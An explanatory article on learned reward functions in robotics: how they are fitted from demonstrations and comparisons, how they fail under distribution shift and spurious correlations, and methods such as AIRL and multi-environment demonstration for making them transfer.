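# Reusing learned reward functions in new situations in robotics

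## Learned rewards and what changes when a robot uses them elsewhere

A reward function assigns a number to a state of the world or a course of behaviour, with higher numbers meaning better. Roboticists use reward functions to specify what a person wants a robot to do. They can write one by hand or fit one to human input (demonstrations, comparisons between two attempts, video), which is called a learned reward function. People who learn a reward function usually want to reuse it with objects, rooms, robot bodies or instructions that were not in the training data.

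*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a person who is packing for an art class and shows a robot how to put a paintbrush into a bag. At a later session the paintbrush is gone, and the table holds molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. A human assistant would pack the clay. The robot learned its reward from scenes with a paintbrush, so its score for the clay could be almost any number. Choosing the object most like a paintbrush does not obviously help, because the scrubber looks more like one than the clay does, and the word "toothbrush" is closer to "paintbrush" than "clay" is. The practical question is when similar appearance or wording is a safe guide to what people want.

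### States, trajectories, policies and rewards

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints and the positions of the objects on a table. When the robot takes an action, the state changes. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task is called a trajectory. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. It can specify one action for each state or give a probability to each possible action.

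In the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, the reward function is a separate ingredient from the physics that determines which state follows which action. The best policy is the one whose trajectories collect the most reward on average. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the total over a trajectory as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number no greater than 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

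Writing a good reward by hand is hard even for ordinary chores. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of setting a table. The reward should reflect where the cutlery ends up, how carefully the robot handles the plates, whether it points a knife at someone on the way, and how long the job takes. If the reward omits one of these, the robot may neglect it.

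### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that explains them. (Ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way: it starts from a reward and finds a policy by trial and error.) A common first step is to describe each trajectory ξ by a list of measurements φ(ξ), its features, such as how close the gripper came to each object. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

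R(ξ) = θ·φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Learning the reward means finding the weights θ, but many sets of weights explain the same demonstrations. For example, if every weight is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so any demonstration is optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose that researchers still use, Amin and colleagues among them. They treat the demonstrator as someone who usually, though not always, does what scores well:

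p(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only three trajectories were possible, with rewards 2, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Equal rewards give equal probabilities, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. (This form holds where actions have certain outcomes. Where chance plays a part, the formula also includes the probability of each outcome, so that the weights do not have to account for luck.)

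The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one that adds no further preference among trajectories. To fit the weights, the learning algorithm compares each feature's average in the demonstrations with the average that the current weights predict, and adjusts that feature's weight by the difference. If the paintbrush ends up in the bag in every demonstration but in only half of the predicted trajectories, the weight on that feature goes up. The algorithm stops when the two averages agree for every feature.

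### Learning a reward from comparisons

Demonstrations are not always easy to give. An alternative is to show a person two attempts and ask which is better. The usual model for the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that the person picks attempt A over attempt B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

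This is the maximum-entropy formula with the field cut down to two trajectories.

Suppose the current reward function gives 2.0 to attempt A, in which the robot lowers the paintbrush into the bag, and 1.0 to attempt B, in which it drops the brush in from a height. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that the person will choose A with probability 0.73. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. If they choose B, the training step narrows the gap between the two scores.

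The calculation would give the same result if the scores were 102 and 101. Comparisons therefore do not determine the reward's zero point, and a score of 2.0 on its own does not mean that an attempt was good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends judging the result by held-out comparisons, calibration and downstream behaviour instead of treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

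*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in rewards matters, and comparisons are independent of one another. These assumptions often fail in practice. For robots, the single-number assumption looks like the weakest. Torne and colleagues point out that when one attempt is faster and the other safer, "which is better?" may have no clear answer. They let people name their own criteria and compare attempts on each one. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the resulting policies beat those trained on overall preferences or on success labels alone by 38 percentage points. Their method also trains the policy on the separate scores, so the gain does not isolate the effect of reducing preferences to a single number.

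### Why a reward might carry over when a copied policy does not

The main alternative to learning a reward is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions. Its errors compound because a small mistake takes the robot to a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where another mistake is more likely. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two approaches using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may have learned to turn right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. A reward that favours high speed limits and few stop signs still applies there.

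In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two early researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) explains that a slight change in the environment can greatly affect a policy while leaving the reward unchanged. The same is true of a change of body. Motions that suit a human arm may be clumsy or impossible for a gripper, but where the person thinks the paintbrush belongs does not depend on what moves it.

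Ziebart and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. They collected location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. They fitted a single set of weights to trips with many destinations. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on expected travel time alone.

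So one reward served many destinations, which is a modest form of reuse. It was an easy test because the city and the drivers stayed the same, and a left turn or a mile of interstate meant the same thing on every trip. The molding clay is a harder case because it is not clear which of the old features, if any, should apply to it.

### What goes wrong under distribution shift

Learning methods rely on the assumption that deployment data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) defines distribution shift as the failure of that assumption. A new object, room, robot body or instruction can cause it. A learned reward is as vulnerable to it as a learned policy, since both are functions fitted to a limited set of examples.

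A learned reward can fail in a new scene when the training data don't separate two of its features. Suppose the packing reward has one feature that equals 1 when the paintbrush is in the bag and another that equals 1 when any art supply is in the bag. In every training scene the paintbrush is the only art supply, so the two features always agree and the data determine only the sum of their weights. If that sum is 2, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit the demonstrations or comparisons equally well, but they give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for a bag that contains clay but no paintbrush. This ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning was harmless while the scenes stayed the same, and maximum entropy does not remove it here.

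A spurious correlation occurs when a feature accompanies success in the training data but isn't what the person cares about. Amin and colleagues give another example, in which someone demonstrates carrying a coffee cup well clear of a laptop and the robot learns a reward for avoiding laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. They distinguish this from a second failure, in which the reward matches the person's wishes on familiar scenes but gives arbitrary values to objects it has no data on. More demonstrations with the same paintbrush would not fix either problem.

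### Measuring similarity, and measuring success

One response to an unfamiliar object is to treat it like the most similar familiar one, which requires a measure of similarity. Most such measures work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image, a video or a piece of text, and the standard way to compare two of them is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

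The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Amin and colleagues compute it for pictures of objects using the image network DINO, and for descriptions of objects using the text network BERT. Both measure surface similarity, meaning closeness in appearance or wording, and neither calculation takes the art class into account.

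Researchers often use pairwise accuracy, also known as win rate, to test whether a reward still works after such a substitution. They take pairs of trajectories for which they know the person's preference and count how often the preferred one gets the higher reward, with a tie counting as one half.

On the new table, the person prefers packing the clay to packing either the toothbrush or the scrubber. A reward that responds only to paintbrushes gives zero to all three attempts, so both pairs are ties and the pairwise accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If the robot treats the toothbrush as a paintbrush because the names are close, it gets the toothbrush pair wrong and still ties on the other. Accuracy falls to 25%, so a bad match can be worse than none. Two pairs are far too few for a real test; Amin and colleagues average over 250 for each scene.

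### What a robot does with a reward

How much an error in a learned reward matters depends on how the robot uses the reward. In planning, the robot uses a model of its surroundings to predict where several sequences of actions would lead, and adds up the reward along each one. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and can then plan again. A simpler method skips the search and scores a short list of ready-made candidates. Amin and colleagues did this with a real robot arm, using sets of four trajectories that each moved a different object. When the robot only has to choose from a list, only the order of the scores matters, and errors about anything not on the list do no harm.

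A reward can also be used to select training data from recordings. Gammelli and colleagues describe ranking past attempts by total reward and training a policy to imitate only the top few per cent. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a single general-purpose reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from humans, then used it to pick the 100 segments most relevant to a task from unlabelled recordings. Policies fine-tuned on those segments succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those fine-tuned on the best rival method's selection.

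Monitoring requires scores with an absolute meaning, because an alarm needs a threshold. Training on comparisons alone does not produce such scores. Liang and colleagues add a second training signal, the fraction of the task completed, which ties the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 attempts at seven tasks, their model detected failures with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.81, against 0.74 for the next best. This result is less impressive than it looks because 70 of the attempts were failures. If failure is the class that F1 counts, a monitor that always raised the alarm would score about 0.82 on the pooled attempts.

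Training a policy is the most demanding use of a learned reward, and it can bring large gains. With Robometer's scores as the reward, Liang and colleagues raised a robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. With a rival reward model, the success rate reached 55%. They attribute the gap to that model's tendency to give full marks for unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that does so by mistake. Exploration also produces drops, collisions and half-finished attempts that look little like the reward model's training data, so the model can face a distribution shift during policy training even in a familiar room with familiar objects.

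## Working out which kind of change the reward will face

Before reusing a learned reward, it helps to write down what will differ between the training scenes and the new ones. Moving the camera changes almost every pixel but nothing the person cares about, while a new purpose can change which objects belong in the bag without changing any pixels. No single measure of surface similarity handles both cases, and they need different remedies.

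### Seven kinds of change

Several groups have tested learned rewards by changing one thing at a time. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same simulated attempts from two camera views. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of current reward models on 35 two-armed tasks, varying the robot, the surroundings or the instruction. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) swapped the colours of two cubes. Two older studies, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) and *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), used simpler simulated tasks for which the researchers knew the true reward.

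| What changes | What a surface measure registers | What the person cares about | A concrete failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance and camera view | A large difference, in nearly every pixel | The task, which is the same | Li and colleagues found that a second camera shifted the output of ReWiND, a model that estimates progress, by 18.5% |
| Object identity | Whether the new object looks like the old one or has a similar name | Whether it serves the same purpose | Hwang and colleagues trained a reward on scenes where the larger cube was always red; it then scored the smaller red cube higher |
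| Layout and goal position | Little, since most of the scene is the same | Whether the robot reaches a goal | Michaud and colleagues added a second goal to a map, and reaching a goal scored about 0 instead of 1 |
| Robot body and dynamics | A different arm in every frame, with different motions | What happens to the objects | Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon tracked progress through repetitive tasks less well on another robot (correlation 0.40, down from 0.52) |
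| Instruction | A word or two | A different task | Liu and colleagues found that Robo-Dopamine, which judges progress against a demonstration, usually gave the same credit when the instruction named another object |
| Purpose or context | Possibly nothing | Which objects now count | Amin and colleagues note that clay belongs with "art supplies" but not "painting supplies"; a reward fitted to the wider purpose would still pack it |
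| The policy's own search for reward | States that look less and less like the training data | The same as before | Tien and colleagues trained an arm to reach a target, and it learned to spin |

Surface similarity understates how much two situations have in common after a change of camera or robot, because the images differ but the task is the same. It overstates this after a change of instruction or purpose. New objects can cause either error, as the toothbrush and clay examples show. In the last row, the scene is unchanged, but the policy moves into states missing from the training data because the reward function scores them highly.

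For current general-purpose models, a new robot or room seems to matter less than a small change in the task. Liu and colleagues measured how often a successful attempt got a higher final score than a failed one. With Robometer, this happened 81% of the time in the standard setting, 85% with another robot and 79% in changed surroundings. The recordings differ between settings, so the rise to 85% probably reflects easier recordings. These results fit Liang and colleagues' own finding that Robometer can tell tasks apart across unfamiliar robots, viewpoints and scenes.

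The instruction test gave much worse results. Liu and colleagues took videos of successful attempts and wrote four false versions of each instruction, changing the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. They counted how often the true instruction scored higher than all four false ones, which would happen 20% of the time with random scores. The rate was 29% for Robometer and 70% for the best model, Flora, which was trained to grade partly completed attempts. Object changes were the hardest. When only the object differed, Robometer scored the true instruction higher 54% of the time, little better than chance.

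Reward models can make basic errors in judging placement. *RoboReward* (2026) tests Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on a robot's attempt to put a toy monkey on top of a yellow towel. The attempt ended with the monkey hovering above the towel, which looks a lot like success in the last frame, and the model gave it 5 out of 5.

Models that rely on a single demonstration were more sensitive to changes in surroundings. ProcVLM, which Liu and colleagues adapted to each task with one demonstration, separated successes from failures 83% of the time in the standard setting and 72% in changed surroundings. A reward fitted to a handful of demonstrations in one kitchen is probably closer to ProcVLM's case than to Robometer's.

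### A wrong rule, or the right rule with unreliable output

The two failures that Amin and colleagues distinguish have different remedies. Correcting a wrong rule, such as "avoid laptops", requires data that distinguish it from the right one. Fixing unreliable output on an unfamiliar object requires data on that object or a way of treating it as a familiar one.

The laptop example has the same ambiguity as the paintbrush and the art supplies. Let x be the closeness of the carried object to a laptop, and y the closeness of any liquid to any electronic device, both running from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). The reward subtracts a penalty for each:

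R = −(a·x + b·y)

In every training attempt the robot carries coffee past a laptop, so x and y are always equal and R = −(a + b)·x. The person compares an attempt that keeps its distance (x = y = 0.2) with one that passes close by (x = y = 0.8), and chooses the more distant one about 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model this implies a gap of about 3 between the two scores, so a + b must be about 5. Three of the possible splits of that total give these scores:

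| Weights (a, b) | Training: coffee far from laptop | Training: coffee close to laptop | New: dry book close to laptop | New: coffee close to camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | −1 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | −1 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| (0, 5) | −1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The training columns are identical, so a held-out test drawn from the same scenes cannot distinguish the three rewards. In the new scenes, the person would rather see the book near the laptop than the coffee near the camera. The three rewards give that choice probabilities of 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98.

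The split between a and b depends on the learning algorithm. Because x always equals y, each step of plain gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount, so training doesn't change the difference between them. Starting both at zero leads to the equal split, as does the common penalty on squared weights. A single comparison between the book and the coffee at the camera would favour one split over the others.

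Hwang and colleagues tested a close variant of this example in simulation, in which the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the colours were swapped for the test. When the reward model worked from images, its pairwise accuracy on the picking task fell from 83% to 17%. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if the reward responded only to colour. On the pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. Accuracy fell less for rewards that worked from numerical state descriptions, from 98% to 54% for picking and from 100% to 99% for pushing. A perfect correlation in the data can therefore lead to a wrong rule but doesn't always do so, and colour may be easier than size to learn from an image.

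### How to tell the two apart

Accuracy far below 50% is good evidence of a wrong rule, since arbitrary scores should be right about half the time. Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, because it could come from arbitrary scores or from the equal split in the example.

A tester can start with familiar objects in combinations that break the old correlation, such as an empty cup next to the laptop. A reward that still penalises closeness to the laptop has the wrong rule. If the reward passes these tests and fails only when a camera or some clay appears, unreliable output is the likelier cause. The tester can then replace the new object with a known counterpart in the state description and score the attempts again. If the reward ranks them correctly when the clay is treated as a paintbrush, the old rule was adequate. Amin and colleagues use this kind of substitution to reuse a reward, but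 a tester using it for diagnosis should replace only the unfamiliar object. Their full method also relabels objects that a language model classifies as irrelevant, which could hide a wrong rule.

Another check is to fit the reward several times from different random starting points. If the copies score the clay differently, those scores are unreliable. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the reward is reliable, because every copy may have learned to rely on colour. Confidence estimates have the same limitation. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that quantifies the confidence of its predictions, which is useful when, for example, something blocks the camera's view. But a reward that relies on colour could give wrong scores with high confidence for every swapped pair.

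If a model takes an instruction, the tester can also check how often it gives equal credit to the true and false instructions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, every version of Robo-Dopamine did this more than half the time for each of the four kinds of change, so these models often ignored the instruction. Flora never gave equal credit, but in 19% of cases it gave more credit to the instruction with the wrong object. It therefore responded to the wording but sometimes got the meaning wrong.

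*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the general condition that a robust reward should not change with attributes that have no bearing on quality, such as the length of a response. Swapping the colours of the cubes, then, should not change the scores. A reward that gave every attempt the same score would also pass this test, so the score also has to change when the robot picks up the smaller cube.

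Hwang and colleagues propose collecting a short reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits the embedding of a trajectory into a part that lies along the embedding of the reason and a remainder, and trains the reward so that the first part accounts for the choice. On four tasks with images, accuracy on the swapped colours was at least 96% on every task, compared with 53% to 87% for a model trained on the same comparisons without reasons. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task did little to improve the methods that lacked this split. The results are encouraging, but a program generated both the preferences and the reasons, and people may give vaguer reasons or leave out the one that matters.

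### Rewards that match in training and compute something else

Michaud and colleagues trained their reward models directly on the true reward values, which is easier than learning the reward from people. In their simplest task, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid to a goal block, which appears at random in one of two corners. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model took the grid before and after each move as input, and its output closely matched the true reward.

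To find out how the model computed its output, the researchers made a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to each pixel. The output depended little on the picture from before the move. This was odd, because the true reward takes the goal's position from that picture and then checks whether the agent has covered it. The researchers guessed that the model had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. This rule matches the true reward throughout training, because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

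They checked the guess with hand-made pictures. When they removed the goal block, the model gave a score near 1, as if the agent had reached the goal. With two blocks, one of them covered by the agent, it gave a score near 0. With many blocks, the score was negative.

The learned reward was therefore wrong almost everywhere on a new map with a goal in both corners. Yet a policy trained on it did about as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored about 0, which was still slightly more than anything else scored. Michaud and colleagues describe a case, which they did not test, where the policy would fail. If the map contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would get no true reward.

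A reward model for the Atari game Seaquest relied mostly on the score display. With the display removed, its output became noisy, but a policy trained on that output still earned 540 points, against 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. With the display in place, the figures were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward did no worse in relative terms without the display. A spurious feature is therefore a reason to investigate, but whether it makes the robot behave badly depends on whether it changes how the reward ranks the outcomes the robot can reach. The same caution applies to the camera test. The output of Li and colleagues' own model, DiTaR, shifted by only 3.2%, against 18.5% for ReWiND, but a shift that lowered every attempt's score equally would not change the ranking.

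### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues found cases where the order did change, although the standard test of the reward did not reveal this. They learned rewards from comparisons in three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The trajectories came from an expert policy with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, and they used the true reward to decide every comparison. The largest data set held 52,326 comparisons from 324 trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

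| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so poor policy training does not explain the gap. In Reacher, the bad policy's total was 45.0 and the good policy's was 3.4.

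The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Fast motion was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the learned reward favoured spinning, even at speeds far beyond those in the data. In Feeding, the learned reward used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, while the true reward uses the distance. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from in front of the face, where the two agree. The learned reward keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed high because they came from the same process as the training pairs.

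This case is also hard to classify as either a wrong rule or unreliable output. The signed difference is a wrong rule, but the error only appears in a region with almost no data. Testing on familiar states would not have caught it. A tester would have had to think of placing the spoon behind the head.

Tien and colleagues then varied five factors:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing joint angles and speeds from the Reacher model's input improved the policy, and the more of them they removed the better it did. This did not help in Feeding, where the misleading quantity was one the reward needed.
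- **Network size.** Only Feeding with the largest data set benefited steadily from a larger reward model.
- **Errors in the preferences.** Simulated human errors left test accuracy high while the policies became much worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that had less training data.
- **Missing information.** A Feeding reward that could not observe the food led to 4% success, compared with 97% for one that could. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same blind spot succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the gap in the reward's input did the damage.
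- **Complex criteria.** Scratching depends on contact, movement and force together. More data, a larger network and error-free preferences did not produce a working reward, but adding a ready-made "scratched" feature improved the results drastically.

The reward networks were small (two hidden layers in the main experiments) and the preferences were synthetic, so the exact success rates may not be a good guide to current models. Some training also went better. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running task whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger data sets gave a reward that was more or less right. The gap between accuracy and behaviour is still a serious problem for anyone who plans to train a policy on a reward checked only on held-out pairs.

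### The shift that a policy causes

Later work has found the same problem in large pretrained reward models. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against Robometer. The policy's success rate rose, but so did wrong-object failures, in which the robot does the requested action to an object the instruction did not name.

The mix of states can also change when the learned reward is not used in training. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) examines a model that only monitors success while the policy learns from the true signal. As the policy improved, the monitor wrongly accepted fewer failures in total but a larger share of those that remained. For example, a monitor might accept 8 of 40 failures at first and 4 of 10 later. This is probably because training removes the obvious failures first and leaves those that resemble success. An error rate measured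 before training may therefore understate the rate afterwards, even with the same robot in the same room.

Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy near familiar states by adding a penalty for leaving the training distribution. Performance got worse because the policy exploited the penalty too. They suggest better data coverage and repeated rounds of human feedback instead. *Position* (2026), a paper on training data for robot reward models, calls for the release of large collections of dangerous, failed and noisy robot behaviour, with simulators to generate more.

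Such data should help, though probably not if the failures are random. Tien and colleagues' data already included trajectories made up entirely of random actions, and these did not prevent the spinning arm or the spoon behind the head. The data lacked bad attempts that the learned reward scored highly. One way to find such attempts is to train a policy on the reward in simulation, show people the behaviour that scores best, and add their judgements to the data before fitting the reward again.

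## Learning a reward from demonstrations so that it carries over

Demonstrations can leave a reward ambiguous even when every object in the new setting is familiar. Rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to different behavior once actions have different effects, for example because a wall has moved or a joint has failed. The methods in this section mostly learn from recorded states and actions, such as object positions and motor commands. Several address changes in the dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows an action.

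### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Let h be any function that gives a number to each state, and let s′ be the state that follows s. Adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward at every step is called potential-based shaping. Over an attempt of N steps, the additions come to

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + … = γᴺh(s_N) − h(s₀)

because everything in between cancels. Attempts from the same start share the same h(s₀), and with γ below 1 the other term fades as the attempt gets longer. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every long attempt and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't distinguish the true reward from a shaped version of it.

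Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, as long as s′ is the state the robot actually reaches. But if the algorithm fits a reward only to states and actions, the reward can include the value of the state each action led to under the old dynamics, which may be wrong under new ones.

Suppose a robot arm holds a paintbrush and has two commands. Command A puts the brush in the bag and command B drops it on the floor. The true reward is 1 for every step the brush spends in the bag. With γ = 0.9, A yields a total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 and B yields 0. Let h be the highest discounted total reward available from each state, which is 9 at the start, 10 in the bag and 0 on the floor. The shaped reward at the start is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for A and 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for B, and it is 0 at every later step. A's total is still 9 higher than B's. Then someone mounts the arm the other way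 round, which swaps what the two commands do.

| Arm | Command | Where the brush ends up | True total | Total under the stored shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | Bag | 9 | 0 |
| Original | B | Floor | 0 | −9 |
| Reversed | A | Floor | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | B | Bag | 9 | −9 |

On the reversed arm, a policy trained on the stored reward drops the brush every time.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

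Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the shaping a place of its own. It learns a score in two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Training alternates between a policy and a classifier. The policy attempts the task, and the classifier learns to distinguish its steps from the demonstrator's. The classifier's probability that a step came from the demonstrator is exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking that action. The policy then trains to make its steps harder to distinguish. When the classifier does no better than chance, exp(f) equals the demonstrator's own probability of each action, so f as a whole contains little more information than the demonstrator's policy. The user keeps g for the new environment and discards h.

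Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and g takes only the state as input. Otherwise g could store the old effects of actions, as in the example of the reversed arm.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The dynamics link all states to one another. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

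If a robot on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step, it never chooses between a black square and a white one, so the two colours are not linked. Adding 5 to the reward of every black square would then add the same total to every attempt of the same length from a given start, so you could not tell from the demonstrations whether it had been added. Letting the robot stay where it is would link the two colours.

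In one of the original simulated tests, the demonstrator went round the left side of a wall, but only the right side was open in the test environment. AIRL with a state-only g consistently reached the goal, while rewards that also took actions as input encouraged the blocked route. In another test, the researchers disabled and shrank two legs of a four-legged robot. A policy trained on the AIRL reward learned to crawl on the other two and scored 130, compared with −59 for a copied policy and 316 for one trained on the true reward. So the reward carried over, but performance was well below what the true reward produced. The state-only restriction can also lower performance when the robot and environment stay the same. On Half Cheetah, it cut the score from 1,840 to 892.

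*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several later implementations transferred poorly in certain contexts. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the linking condition in terms of the rank of the transition matrix and describes it as easy to satisfy in practice, so the other conditions may be the more serious obstacle. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the split is only approximate when outcomes involve chance or g depends on actions. Both are common in robotics, since grasps can slip and it matters how hard a gripper squeezes.

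### Demonstrating under more than one set of dynamics

Another remedy is to collect demonstrations in several environments. If the person demonstrates on both the original and the reversed arm, they use command A on one and B on the other, which a fixed preference for either command can't explain. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which two experts with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics are enough for transfer to any dynamics. For a single expert, the guarantee covers only local changes in the dynamics.

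*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) addresses how to choose the environments. After some initial demonstrations, its algorithm estimates which parts of the reward are still uncertain. It then requests the next demonstration in the available environment where the best policy depends most on those parts. In a robotics lab, the environments could differ in mass, friction or starting position, which are easy to vary compared with getting more of a skilled operator's time.

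Rewards learned from 100 demonstrations were tested on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, and the measure was the worst loss relative to the expert. The training environments came from a set of ten that either varied evenly or included some environments much more alike than others.

| How the demonstrations were collected | Worst loss, evenly varied set | Worst loss, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the algorithm from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
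| Reward, environments taken in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloned policy, one environment only | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the evenly varied set, nearly all the benefit came from having several environments, and little from choosing among them. More surprisingly, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy (last two rows), so the usual argument for learning a reward can fail if the demonstrations lack variety.

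In a test with 100 small mazes, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no reachable goal, which are informative about the reward because an expert who wanders at random in them shows that the reachable squares are all equally good.

These results come from environments with at most 49 states. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. Even under these assumptions, Villin and colleagues' bound on the error has a part that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This part covers aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals, including the rewards of states the demonstrator could never reach. For example, if there was no clay in training, a bag with clay in it is such a state.

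### New starting positions and new goals

A reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same, if it gives no guidance away from the demonstrated paths. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a point that has to reach the centre of a plane. From four demonstrations that approached along the arms of an X, AIRL learned a reward that was high on those paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so it gave little guidance to a policy that started between the arms.

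BC-IRL changes what the reward is trained to do. It adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it imitates the demonstrations, using two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, the current policy acts in the environment, the current reward scores the states it visits, and the policy takes a training step towards higher scores.
2. In the outer loop, the algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the demonstrated states. The loss is the average of (π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the policy's action and a is the demonstrator's.
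3. The algorithm works out how a small change in each reward parameter would have altered the policy's training step, and through it the loss. It changes the reward in the direction that lowers the loss.

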